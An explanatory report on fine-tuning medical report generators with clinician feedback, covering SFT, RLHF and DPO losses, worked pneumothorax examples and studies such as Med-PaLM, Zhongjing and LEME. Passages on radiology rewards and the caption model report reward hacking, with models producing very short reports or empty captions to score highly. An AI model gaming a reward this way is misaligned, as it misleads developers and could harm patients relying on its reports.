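# Clinician Feedback in the Fine-Tuning of Medical Report Generators, and How It Differs from General RLHF

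## How report generators are trained, and what RLHF adds

A medical report generator is a model that writes all or part of a medical report from images or patient records. A clinician reads the draft before deciding what to do. Much of the research concerns the chest X-ray, the most common medical imaging study in the world according to *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019).

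Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a chest X-ray shows a small pneumothorax, a thin rim of air between the top of the right lung and the chest wall. Ordinarily, a radiologist dictates a report with two main parts. The findings describe what is in the image, here the pneumothorax, no fluid and a heart of normal size. The impression gives the radiologist's conclusion, often in a single line. The emergency physician reads it and decides whether to drain the air, keep the patient under observation or look for another cause. With a report generator, the model writes the first draft, and the radiologist corrects and signs it before the physician decides. If the draft leaves out the pneumothorax and nobody notices, the patient may be sent home with the condition.

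Developers usually build a report generator on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as input and produces text. MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, is a typical example. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025), an image encoder converts the X-ray, resized to 896 by 896 pixels, into numerical vectors. A language model then uses these vectors and a written instruction to produce the report one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

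### Learning from old reports

The usual training data come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 227,835 reports and 377,110 images from 65,379 patients who came to the emergency department of a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016. Radiologists dictated the reports during routine care, with the reason for the examination and the patient's earlier images at hand. The published reports omit the section of clinical information. A model that receives one X-ray and learns to reproduce the matching text therefore learns to write about things that are not in its input. For example, one sample report in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) refers to air and fluid "previously seen" around a lung. Generated reports can also contain such references. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi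 and colleagues, 2025) describes later work that had to train a vision-language model to stop inventing comparisons with earlier examinations.

Training on these reports normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs. For an image $I$ and a radiologist's report made of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$, *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* (2025) writes the loss, averaged over all the training reports, as

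$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid I, r_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the next token, given the image and the tokens so far. Every token enters the sum with the same weight. Say the radiologist wrote "small" before "pneumothorax", and the model had given that word a probability of 0.2 because it favoured "no". The cost is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. If the radiologist wrote "normal" and the model gave that word 0.2 because it favoured "unremarkable", the cost is also 1.61. The first error reverses the diagnosis and the second changes nothing. Reports in MIMIC-CXR run to about 145 words on average, and many of those words are stock phrases.

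Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, argue that SFT for this reason pushes models towards frequent terms and common sentence structures, and away from rare but important findings such as tumours or fractures. Liu, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, also warn of overfitting to "superficial boilerplate patterns", and *Astra* (2026) reports a similar problem for CT scans. All three papers propose reinforcement learning as the solution, so the researchers have some reason to exaggerate SFT's faults, but the weakness does follow from the loss. MedGemma's developers also found that reinforcement learning generalised better. However, they tested report writing on an earlier version of the model because it matched the MIMIC-CXR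 style more closely, and some standard metrics are sensitive to style.

SFT also rewards the model for omitting what the old reports omit. Johnson and colleagues' automatic count covers one section of each MIMIC-CXR report, usually the impression. By that count, radiologists asserted a pneumothorax in 4.1% of reports and explicitly denied one in 18.6%. They asserted a fracture in 1.7% and explicitly denied one in 0.4%, and about 97% of reports didn't mention fractures in that section. The radiologist may have looked for a fracture and found none, or fractures may not have been relevant to that exam.

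### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's choices between answers instead of on example answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare two texts than to write a good one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it at OpenAI to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

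RLHF starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each input $x$, the developers sample several outputs, and human labellers rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers four to nine outputs at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Each pair has a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$.

The developers then train a reward model, which predicts how a person would score an output and stands in for that person during the rest of training. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model:

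$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ across all the pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to the score of every draft for one X-ray leaves the probabilities unchanged. The reward model can therefore rank drafts for a patient, but it has no fixed score above which a draft is good enough, and one draft still wins when both miss the pneumothorax.

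Finally, the developers train the main model to score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score from the reward model $r_\phi$. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{ref}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the output probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the main model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure. It is a risk in radiology, where *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement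 Learning* (2025) describes one automatic reward that led to very short reports.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best model is the starting model reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

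Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output and is very expensive to estimate. It is the same for both members of a pair, however, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the model itself. Let $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)$ be the log-ratio of an output: how much likelier training has made it than it was at the start, on a logarithmic scale. The loss is then

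$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

For a report generator, $x$ is the X-ray with its instruction, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected drafts. $D$ is the collection of these triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over them. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ again controls how strongly the loss keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to $\pi_{ref}$.

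### One pair, worked through

The model produces two drafts for the earlier patient with the small pneumothorax. Draft A reads "Small right apical pneumothorax. No effusion," and draft B reads "No pneumothorax or effusion." A radiologist checks both against the image and picks A. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a separate reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The predicted chance that the radiologist prefers A is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the loss on the pair is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. Training would reduce this loss by widening the gap between the two scores.

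DPO works on the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each whole draft:

| | Draft A (preferred) | Draft B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −42 | −38 |
| After some training | −39 | −40 |
| Change | +3 | −2 |

At the start, the model considers B about 55 times as likely as A ($e^4$), as one might expect after SFT on reports where denials of pneumothorax outnumber assertions by more than four to one. The model is still identical to its frozen copy, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0) = 0.69$. After some training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (3 - (-2)) = 0.5$. The loss has fallen to $-\ln \sigma(0.5) = 0.47$, and A is now 2.7 times as likely as B. The pair also has less effect on the parameters, because DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model orders it, and that weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.38.

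A preference pair records which draft the radiologist chose, but not why they chose it or what the emergency physician would have done after reading either one. The calculation would therefore be the same if the radiologist had picked A for its tidier wording.

### Whose preferences

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers and included creative writing, open questions, brainstorming and chat. The labellers had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and also consider whether the answer was true or could do harm. The stated aim was a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Where these conflicted, labellers prioritized helpfulness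 in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

Labellers who supplied training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who supplied none and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% on a two-way choice, so the labellers agreed more than chance would produce but still often disagreed. Reward models trained on some of the labellers predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy, close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Truthfulness also improved, but bias barely changed.

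Early in the InstructGPT project, the labellers also judged whether an output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. That is a sensible reason for a general assistant, but a radiology report requires much less speculation because it has a known kind of reader and often a known decision that depends on it. In this report, the baseline for general RLHF is the InstructGPT arrangement, in which hired labellers give overall preferences across a broad mix of tasks, with no particular use in view.

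### Scoring reports by program

Researchers mostly score reports with software, often using precision, recall, F1 and BLEU. Precision is the share of a model's reported findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the true findings that it reports. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. If a model reports a pneumothorax ten times, eight of them correctly, and sixteen patients had one, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in a draft also occur in the reference report, so it rates "no pneumothorax" and "small pneumothorax" as similar.

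To compute F1 on free text, a program must first turn each report into labels. The CheXpert labeller (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) does this with hand-written rules. It finds mentions of 14 observations, classifies each mention, and combines the results to mark each observation as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. It marks "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain because it checks for hedges before negations. CheXbert (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) is a language model trained first on the CheXpert labeller's output and then on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled. On a separate test, it reached an F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the CheXpert labeller and 0.805 for one radiologist measured against another.

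That is close to human performance on the narrow task of reading reports for 14 labels. The labels record whether a pneumothorax is present, but not how large it is. Hedged statements are harder to label. The CheXpert labeller's F1 for detecting an uncertain pneumonia was 0.82 on reports from Stanford, where it was developed, and 0.47 on reports from MIMIC-CXR. Models are also still scored against the old report, so a model loses points for correctly mentioning a fracture that the radiologist left out.

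### Draft-writing systems in late 2026

In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, an Aidoc tool that analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Reuter (2026) reported in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that Aidoc intends the tool to cover more than 100 findings. The designation brings closer contact with the agency and a faster review, but it does not permit sale. Harrison.ai received the same designation for its own drafting software in late November. Its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), states that the product is for investigational use only and that 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation.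 The company also reports a pilot study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49%, and an internal test in which the drafts contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The second figure does not measure how many of those abnormalities a radiologist would have accepted into the final report.

Related products are further along. A chest X-ray tool that the FDA cleared in September detects and localises suspected abnormalities, a narrower job than drafting a report (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*). HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June, assembles a draft from other AI models' findings and puts it into the radiologist's own template (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows*). The FDA is still working out its approach. In August it asked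 for comments on regulating generative AI (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). In September it awarded a $1.29 million contract to test whether a jury of language models can evaluate generated radiology reports across a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*).

Radiologists would struggle to produce even as much feedback as InstructGPT used. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train that model. At five minutes a case, which is probably optimistic for checking several drafts against an image, ranking reports for the same number of cases would take a radiologist 2,750 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Radiologists are already behind with their ordinary reading, as waiting times for the interpretation of outpatient scans in the US more than doubled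 between 2014 and 2023.

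## Physician demonstrations, ratings and rankings in chat, captioning and image models

A physician with limited time can rank drafts, write a text from scratch, score one, correct one, count its mistakes, or act on it. Each produces a different kind of record, and developers need a training loss suited to it.

### Six forms of judgement

The draft for the patient with the small pneumothorax reads "No pneumothorax or effusion." If a radiologist ignores it and writes "Small right apical pneumothorax. No effusion," the new report is a demonstration. Marking the draft 1 out of 5, or as unacceptable, is a rating. Placing it below another draft for the same X-ray is a ranking, and a ranking of two drafts is a preference pair. An edit keeps the draft and corrects the wrong words. An error count might record one clinically important missed finding. A decision usually comes from the next reader.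 Here, the emergency physician reads the draft and sends the patient home, and the developers can compare that with what should have happened.

| Form | What the physician does | What the model can learn from it | Training loss that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes a report or an answer | Which words a physician would use for this input | SFT loss |
| Rating | Scores one output, often just yes or no | How good an output is on a fixed scale | Policy-gradient loss on the ratings themselves, or squared error for a reward model whose scores then weight the main loss |
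| Ranking | Puts two or more outputs for the same input in order | Which output is better, but not whether any is acceptable | Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model, followed by reinforcement learning, or DPO loss |
| Edit | Corrects an output | Which words were wrong and what should replace them | SFT loss on the corrected text, or DPO loss with the corrected text preferred to the draft |
| Error count | Lists the mistakes, sometimes by severity | How many mistakes an output contains, and of what kind | The same losses as for a rating, with more errors giving a lower score |
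| Decision | Reads the output and chooses a diagnosis or action | Whether the text leads a reader to the right choice | SFT loss plus a term for the predicted quality of the decision |

A yes-or-no rating carries at most one bit of information. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, so a ranking of four carries up to 4.6 bits and yields six preference pairs. A demonstration contains far more information, but much of it is wording that hardly matters. A demonstration also doesn't identify the model's errors, because the physician never sees the model's output. Ratings can mark every draft report for an X-ray as unacceptable, while a ranking only puts the drafts in order.

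In many papers, clinicians score a finished model, so their judgements are used for evaluation and do not affect its training. Physicians' judgements of a model's outputs contribute to training only if they change its weights. RLHF in the full sense also requires a reward model that learns from those judgements.

*Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, 2023) introduced SLOG, a method for training a report generator on the quality of the decisions it leads to. As examples of human guidance in fine-tuning, the paper cites three medical systems (ChatDoctor, ChatCAD and a visual question-answering model) and one that captions photographs. None of the three medical systems was trained on physicians' judgements of its outputs.

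### Demonstrations

In *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built a chatbot for patients' questions from LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta. They first trained the model on 52,000 general instructions so that it could hold a conversation, then fine-tuned it on about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors from HealthCareMagic, an online consultation site. They used software to remove conversations that were too short and removed answers with errors by hand. The data are demonstrations because the doctors wrote their answers for patients, not to train a model, and the team did not ask physicians to judge the chatbot's own answers.

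The test also used physicians' answers as the standard. Li and colleagues put questions from a second site, iCliniq, to ChatDoctor and ChatGPT. They compared each answer with the physician's using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. ChatDoctor's F1 was 0.845 and ChatGPT's was 0.841. The difference is under a third of a standard deviation, and the p-value of about $10^{-111}$ reflects the large number of questions more than the size of that difference. This scoring method also treats the physician's answer as correct. In one of the published examples, a patient with a one-sided headache fears a brain tumour, and the physician replies that a tumour headache would be on both sides and come with vomiting. That isn't true of every tumour, but a model would score higher for repeating it.

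Bazi, Al Rahhal and colleagues (2023), in *Vision–Language Model for Visual Question Answering in Medical Imagery*, built a model that answers questions about a medical image. Its two encoders came from CLIP, a general model that matches images with captions. Only the part that writes the answer was trained, with a log-likelihood loss of the same form as SFT. One of the two datasets, VQA-RAD, contains 3,515 question-and-answer pairs that clinicians wrote about 315 radiology images. Half of the answers are yes or no and the rest are a word or a short phrase, so the clinicians' demonstrations are very short. The best version answered 77.3% of the test questions correctly, according to automatic scoring.

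In *ChatCAD*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a language model, without fine-tuning it, to revise draft chest X-ray reports. They ran the X-rays through existing networks, including one that estimates the probability of five conditions and one that drafts a report. They then turned the results into text and prompted GPT-3 or ChatGPT to revise the draft accordingly. On 300 cases from MIMIC-CXR, average F1 across the five conditions was 0.441 for the drafting network alone and 0.605 with ChatGPT. Recall rose from 0.382 to 0.726, while precision fell from 0.616 to 0.549.

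Banerjee and colleagues mistakenly describe ChatCAD as a fine-tuned language model. Wang and colleagues, who developed ChatCAD, acknowledge that they had not discussed the specifics of their paper with any clinical professionals. The only human preferences in the system came through its language model, a version of GPT-3 that builds on InstructGPT and therefore on the choices of OpenAI's hired labellers.

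None of the three systems uses RLHF. ChatDoctor and the question-answering model were trained by supervised fine-tuning on text that came mostly from clinicians, and ChatCAD uses prompting.

Google adapted Flan-PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, into Med-PaLM using a small set of demonstrations that clinicians wrote for the purpose. For the version in the 2022 preprint *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, five clinicians wrote example answers to consumers' medical questions, and the developers kept 40. Fine-tuning the whole model would have required too much computing and clinician time, so the developers used prompt tuning, which places a short series of extra numerical vectors in front of the input. Training adjusts only those vectors and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. After training, the learned vectors and an ordinary written prompt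 with instructions and examples precede every question.

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, tested the result on 140 questions that were not among the examples. One of nine clinicians rated each answer without knowing whether it came from Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM or another clinician.

| Clinicians' verdict on the answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
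|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

The gains are very large for 40 examples, but incorrect content became slightly more common. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the examples taught Med-PaLM to give more detailed answers, which leave out less but have more room for errors. This is plausible because 40 demonstrations can show a model how thorough and careful to be, but they contain very little medicine and none of the model's own mistakes. Clinicians identified mistakes in their ratings, but the ratings were used only to evaluate the model.

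The harm figures also require caution because raters had to imagine someone acting on an answer and estimate the possible consequences. Singhal and colleagues call these estimates subjective because the work had no specific intended use. Ouyang and colleagues dropped a similar question from the InstructGPT project for much the same reason.

### Ratings

Ratings like those for Med-PaLM are usually reported as a few averages in a table. In *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, Seo, Sharma and colleagues (2019) showed that old ratings can also train a model, in their case one that captions everyday photographs. Their raters were not clinicians, but the method could suit a hospital that has ratings left over from earlier tests.

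The ratings came from a separate study of caption quality. Several models captioned each image, and ten people rated each caption by answering yes or no to the question "Is this a good caption for the image?" The training set has about 130,000 captions, each with an average score between 0 and 1. The captioning model had already learned from 3.3 million captioned web images.

Seo and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, which makes an output more likely if it scores above a baseline and less likely if it scores below. For an image $I$, a caption $c$ and a rating $r$, each update follows

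$$\big(r(c \mid I) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid I)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the caption and $b$ is the baseline. Normally the model writes new captions throughout training, and each needs a score. Here the ratings covered only captions that other models had already written.

One solution is the RLHF recipe: train a reward model on the old ratings and let it score each new caption. The other is to train on the old captions themselves, with their real ratings. This is called off-policy training, because the captions don't come from the model in training. Each update then needs a correction:

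$$\frac{p_\theta(c \mid I)}{q(c \mid I)}\,\big(r(c \mid I) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid I)$$

Here $q$ is the probability of drawing the caption during training, so the fraction gives less weight to captions that the current model would rarely write. Suppose the average rating, the baseline, is 0.6 and the fraction is 0.5. A caption rated 0.9 gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ and becomes somewhat more likely. A caption rated 0.1 gets $0.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.25$ and becomes less likely. SFT has no such negative update. Seo and colleagues also kept training the model on ordinary captions, which made up half of every batch, to stop it from drifting.

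New raters then judged captions for 1,000 new images, with six raters per caption. The share of "good" verdicts was 66.2% for the original model, 68.4% after off-policy training and 66.0% with the reward model. Adding only the well-rated captions as extra SFT examples made no clear difference (66.7% at best), so much of the off-policy gain seems to have come from the low ratings. In side-by-side comparisons, raters also found the off-policy captions more informative, more correct and slightly more fluent, although the original question had asked only whether a caption was good.

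When Seo and colleagues gave the reward model's scores more weight, the captioning model began to produce the same caption for every image, such as an empty string or a single full stop. The reward model scored these captions above 0.9 because it had not been trained on ratings of captions like them. This reward hacking was easy to notice, but a report generator that exploited a similar gap might produce output whose faults are harder to spot.

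The improvement of about two percentage points took 1.3 million yes-or-no answers. At five seconds each, that is 1,800 hours of work, and checking a report against a chest X-ray takes much longer. A model that imitates the feedback can reduce this work. *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time* (2025) describes models that learn how people would reword captions and then do the rewording themselves when the captioner is in use. This avoids repeated human annotation, but the quality of the result depends on how well the imitation generalises.

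Far fewer ratings had a larger effect in a study of synthetic medical images. In *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, Sun, Goldgof and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise. The training data were 2,048 small images of bone marrow cells, divided evenly among 16 cell types. The synthetic cells looked realistic, but many had the wrong colour or nucleus shape for their type.

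One expert pathologist marked each of 3,936 synthetic images as plausible or implausible. An image was implausible if it failed any of seven criteria, including cell size, nucleus shape and granule pattern. To save time, the pathologist did not record which criteria an image failed. At ten seconds an image, the whole task would take about 11 hours.

A reward model then learned to predict these verdicts by minimising squared error. Sun and colleagues also gave it real images with randomly reassigned cell types, so that it would learn to reject a perfect picture of the wrong cell. That part required no extra work from the pathologist. Finally, they fine-tuned the diffusion model with a reward-weighted loss:

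$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{synthetic}\big[-w(x,c)\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big] + \beta_r\,\mathbb{E}_{real}\big[-\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big]$$

Here $w(x,c)$ is the predicted plausibility of image $x$ as an example of cell type $c$, and $\beta_r$ sets the influence of the real images. The paper codes implausible images as 1, so its version of the formula works only if the labels are reversed. An implausible image gets a small weight in this loss, whereas a badly rated caption in the off-policy method gets a negative one. The procedure is close to RLHF, except that the expert judged images one at a time instead of comparing them.

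In a second round, an expert pathologist judged 400 images from the original model and 400 from the fine-tuned one, and found 21% of the original model's images plausible, compared with 75% of the fine-tuned model's. The share rose from 16% to 100% for basophils, a type of white blood cell, but only from 12% to 40% for monocytes.

The original model's 21% acceptance rate is well below its rate in the first round, when the pathologist accepted 1,484 of its 3,936 images, or 38%. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so either the standard became stricter or a different person applied it. The before-and-after comparison can still be fair, since both sets of images were judged in the second round. But a single expert's yes-or-no verdict is evidently not a stable measure, even with seven written criteria.

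Another test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the images. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the 16 cell types from synthetic images alone and tested them on real ones. The F1 score, out of 100, was 60.3 with images from the original model and 75.8 with images from the fine-tuned one. Automatic feedback from a cell-type classifier gave only 63.5, and training on real images gave 79.0. Even a tenth of the pathologist's ratings, about 390 images, had a marked effect.

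The narrow task probably helped, because the reward model had to judge 16 kinds of small image, whereas a caption or a radiology report can go wrong in many more ways. The pathologist also added knowledge missing from the original dataset, which had grouped band and segmented neutrophils together. After the pathologist labelled examples of each, the model could produce either on request. The distinction is clinically useful because a high proportion of band neutrophils can indicate an acute infection.

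### Rankings

Zhongjing, a Chinese medical chatbot, was trained with the full RLHF procedure, using rankings from medically trained people. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first trained a general Chinese model on medical textbooks, health records and similar text, then fine-tuned it on conversations, including about 70,000 dialogues between real doctors and patients. The doctors' replies were often very brief, so the developers had GPT-3.5 rewrite them in a uniform, friendly style, which made the demonstrations only partly the doctors' own.

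Yang and colleagues recruited six annotators, all medical postgraduates or clinical physicians, to rank four answers to each question. The annotators worked independently, and another medical expert settled any disagreement between two of them. They applied nine criteria in a fixed order of importance, with accuracy and safety first and a warm tone last, and the higher criterion prevailed when two conflicted. The rankings therefore record how six people applied the developers' priorities, which is not quite the same as what physicians prefer. The criteria also left the annotators much less discretion than InstructGPT's labellers had.

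The total was 20,000 ranked "sentences", half from the training data and half new. That makes 120,000 preference pairs if a "sentence" is a question with four answers, or 30,000 if it is a single answer. A reward model was trained on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the chatbot was then trained against that model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

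Yang and colleagues also found that all four answers to some hard questions could be wrong, which a ranking cannot record. They replaced these answers by hand with a reply such as "I'm sorry, I don't know", in effect adding a demonstration where a ranking would have been misleading. A report generator might need something similar for X-rays it cannot read, such as a draft that only refers the image to a radiologist.

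Yang and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF by comparing versions of Zhongjing with and without it. The test dialogues included 200 that were deliberately aggressive, ethically difficult or leading. Human experts judged safety, and GPT-4 judged professionalism and fluency. The largest gains were in safety and answer length, and the others were small. Zhongjing still trailed ChatGPT on safety in some comparisons. The same nine criteria guided the rankings and the evaluation, so the result shows that the model learned the criteria, but not that patients would do better with its advice. The extra length is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues treat it as a sign of more information, but when Med-PaLM's answers became more detailed, slightly more of them contained errors.

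HuatuoGPT, an earlier Chinese medical chatbot, got this feedback from ChatGPT instead of people, but Yang and colleagues still describe its training as RLHF.

Kim, Ai and colleagues (2024) report training LEME, a set of open language models for ophthalmology, using reinforcement learning with close to 30,000 preference-labelled clinical ophthalmology examples. The labels came from GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, rather than from ophthalmologists. About a third of the starting instructions came from a general biomedical dataset.

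The developers collected 30,000 instructions and generated answers with an early version of LEME that had undergone only SFT. GPT-4o scored each answer for truthfulness. An answer with the top score of 5 became the preferred answer in a pair, and a language model altered it to create a less accurate version. An answer with a lower score became the rejected one, and a language model wrote an improved version. The developers then applied a similar procedure for informativeness. They used the resulting 29,747 pairs for DPO.

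Pairs like these are easy to produce, and the difference within each pair is deliberate. But a language model writes the errors on request, and they may not be the errors that matter most in an eye clinic. Clinicians contributed to LEME at other stages. They wrote example questions and 15 seed instructions, which GPT-4o used to generate much of the SFT data, and they rated the finished models. The preference stage uses DPO on AI feedback, so it is not RLHF.

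In one of the evaluations, a senior ophthalmologist scored assessments and treatment plans for 40 real patients without knowing who or what had written them. The scores are out of 5.

| | LEME after SFT | LEME after DPO | Treating clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.28 | 4.36 | 4.85 |
| Specificity | 4.03 | 4.55 | 4.83 |
| Completeness | 3.83 | 4.42 | 4.60 |
| Safety | 4.20 | 4.36 | 4.71 |

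DPO clearly improved specificity and completeness. The differences in factuality and safety were smaller, and Kim and colleagues do not report them as statistically significant. Med-PaLM's training likewise improved completeness more reliably than correctness. In a separate test on 39 patient questions, two ophthalmologists rated LEME after DPO 4.79 for completeness, higher than expert-written answers, which scored 4.56 according to the abstract and 4.33 according to the main text.

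Across the two tests, the ophthalmologists produced 432 sets of scores, slightly more than the roughly 390 ratings that markedly affected the synthetic cells, although treatment plans are a far harder subject. Kim and colleagues used the scores only for evaluation. If they had also trained on them, they would have needed new cases and more of the ophthalmologists' time to test the result.

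## Learning from clinicians' edits and corrections in use

The ophthalmologists who scored LEME's treatment plans had to set time aside for the task. Clinicians who use a report generator at work already judge its output, because every draft must be checked before signing. If the software saves each draft before and after editing, developers collect expert feedback as a by-product of ordinary care.

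Edits also carry more detail than scores. If a clinician rates a ten-line report 2 out of 5, the developers have to guess which line was wrong, whereas an edit shows them which words to change and what to change them to. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) argue in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* that edits therefore suit fields like medicine, where experts have little time to rank outputs for a developer.

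### One draft sentence, four edits

An edit doesn't record why the clinician made it. Suppose a report generator that receives only the current X-ray writes "Small right apical pneumothorax" for four patients, and the radiologist changes the sentence each time.

| Edited sentence | Why the radiologist changed it | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Small **left** apical pneumothorax." | The draft was false: the air is on the left | To get the side right |
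| "Small right apical pneumothorax **and right rib fracture**." | The draft left out a fracture that the X-ray shows | To report fractures |
| "Small right apical **PTX**." | The department abbreviates the word | At most, this department's style |
| "Small right apical pneumothorax, **smaller than yesterday**." | The radiologist has yesterday's X-ray and the model does not | Nothing, unless it also receives yesterday's X-ray |

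A model can learn to report the correct side and the fracture because both are visible in the image. The abbreviation is harmless, but the comparison with yesterday is a problem because the model could only make it up. SFT on the edited reports would train the model toward all four changes equally.

Real edits are often hard to sort into these categories. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared clinicians' final notes with drafts from ambient AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up. When clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added hedging more often than they removed it. A doctor who changes "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia" may be correcting an overconfident draft, following a cautious habit, or thinking of a test result the software never received. The pattern also differed between vendors, so some of the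 added hedging may compensate for how a particular product writes.

### SALT: training on the draft and the edit together

Yao and colleagues developed an early method for learning from clinical edits, called Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training (SALT). They first trained T5-small, a small open language model, to write sections of a clinical note from doctor-patient conversations. Doctors and scribes then corrected its summaries in a dashboard as part of their normal documentation, without instructions from the researchers. The resulting dataset covers 215 visits to 10 physicians. For training, the researchers used 70 notes from seven of those physicians, which gave 1,279 short summaries with their edits.

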